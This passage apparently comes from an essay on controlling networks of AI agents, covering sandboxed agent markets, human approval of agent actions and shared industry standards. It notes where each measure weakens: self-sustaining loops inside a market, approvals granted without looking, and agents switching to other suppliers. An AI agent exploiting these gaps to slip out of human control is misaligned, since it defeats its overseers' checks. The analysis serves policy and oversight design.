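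Separate agent markets divide the ecosystem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend deliberately designed "sandbox" markets with a controlled boundary to the human economy. The boundary could also regulate a food input, since money from outside would have to cross it. It would not stop a loop from forming inside the market, and the simulations of divided chemistries suggest that one could easily form if the agents there help one another enough.

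Some software projects already require human approval for what agents do. Approval is an input that agents can't produce, so requiring it has the same effect as removing the step that needs it until a person agrees. This stops working if people approve everything without looking.

Any of these measures will be weaker if only some companies adopt them, since a network that loses one supplier may switch to another. Cotra proposes minimum standards that AI companies, researchers and governments agree on and enforce "uniformly and fairly". Common standards could make it possible to cut an input that no single company controls, but they would also greatly increase the harm from a badly chosen cut.
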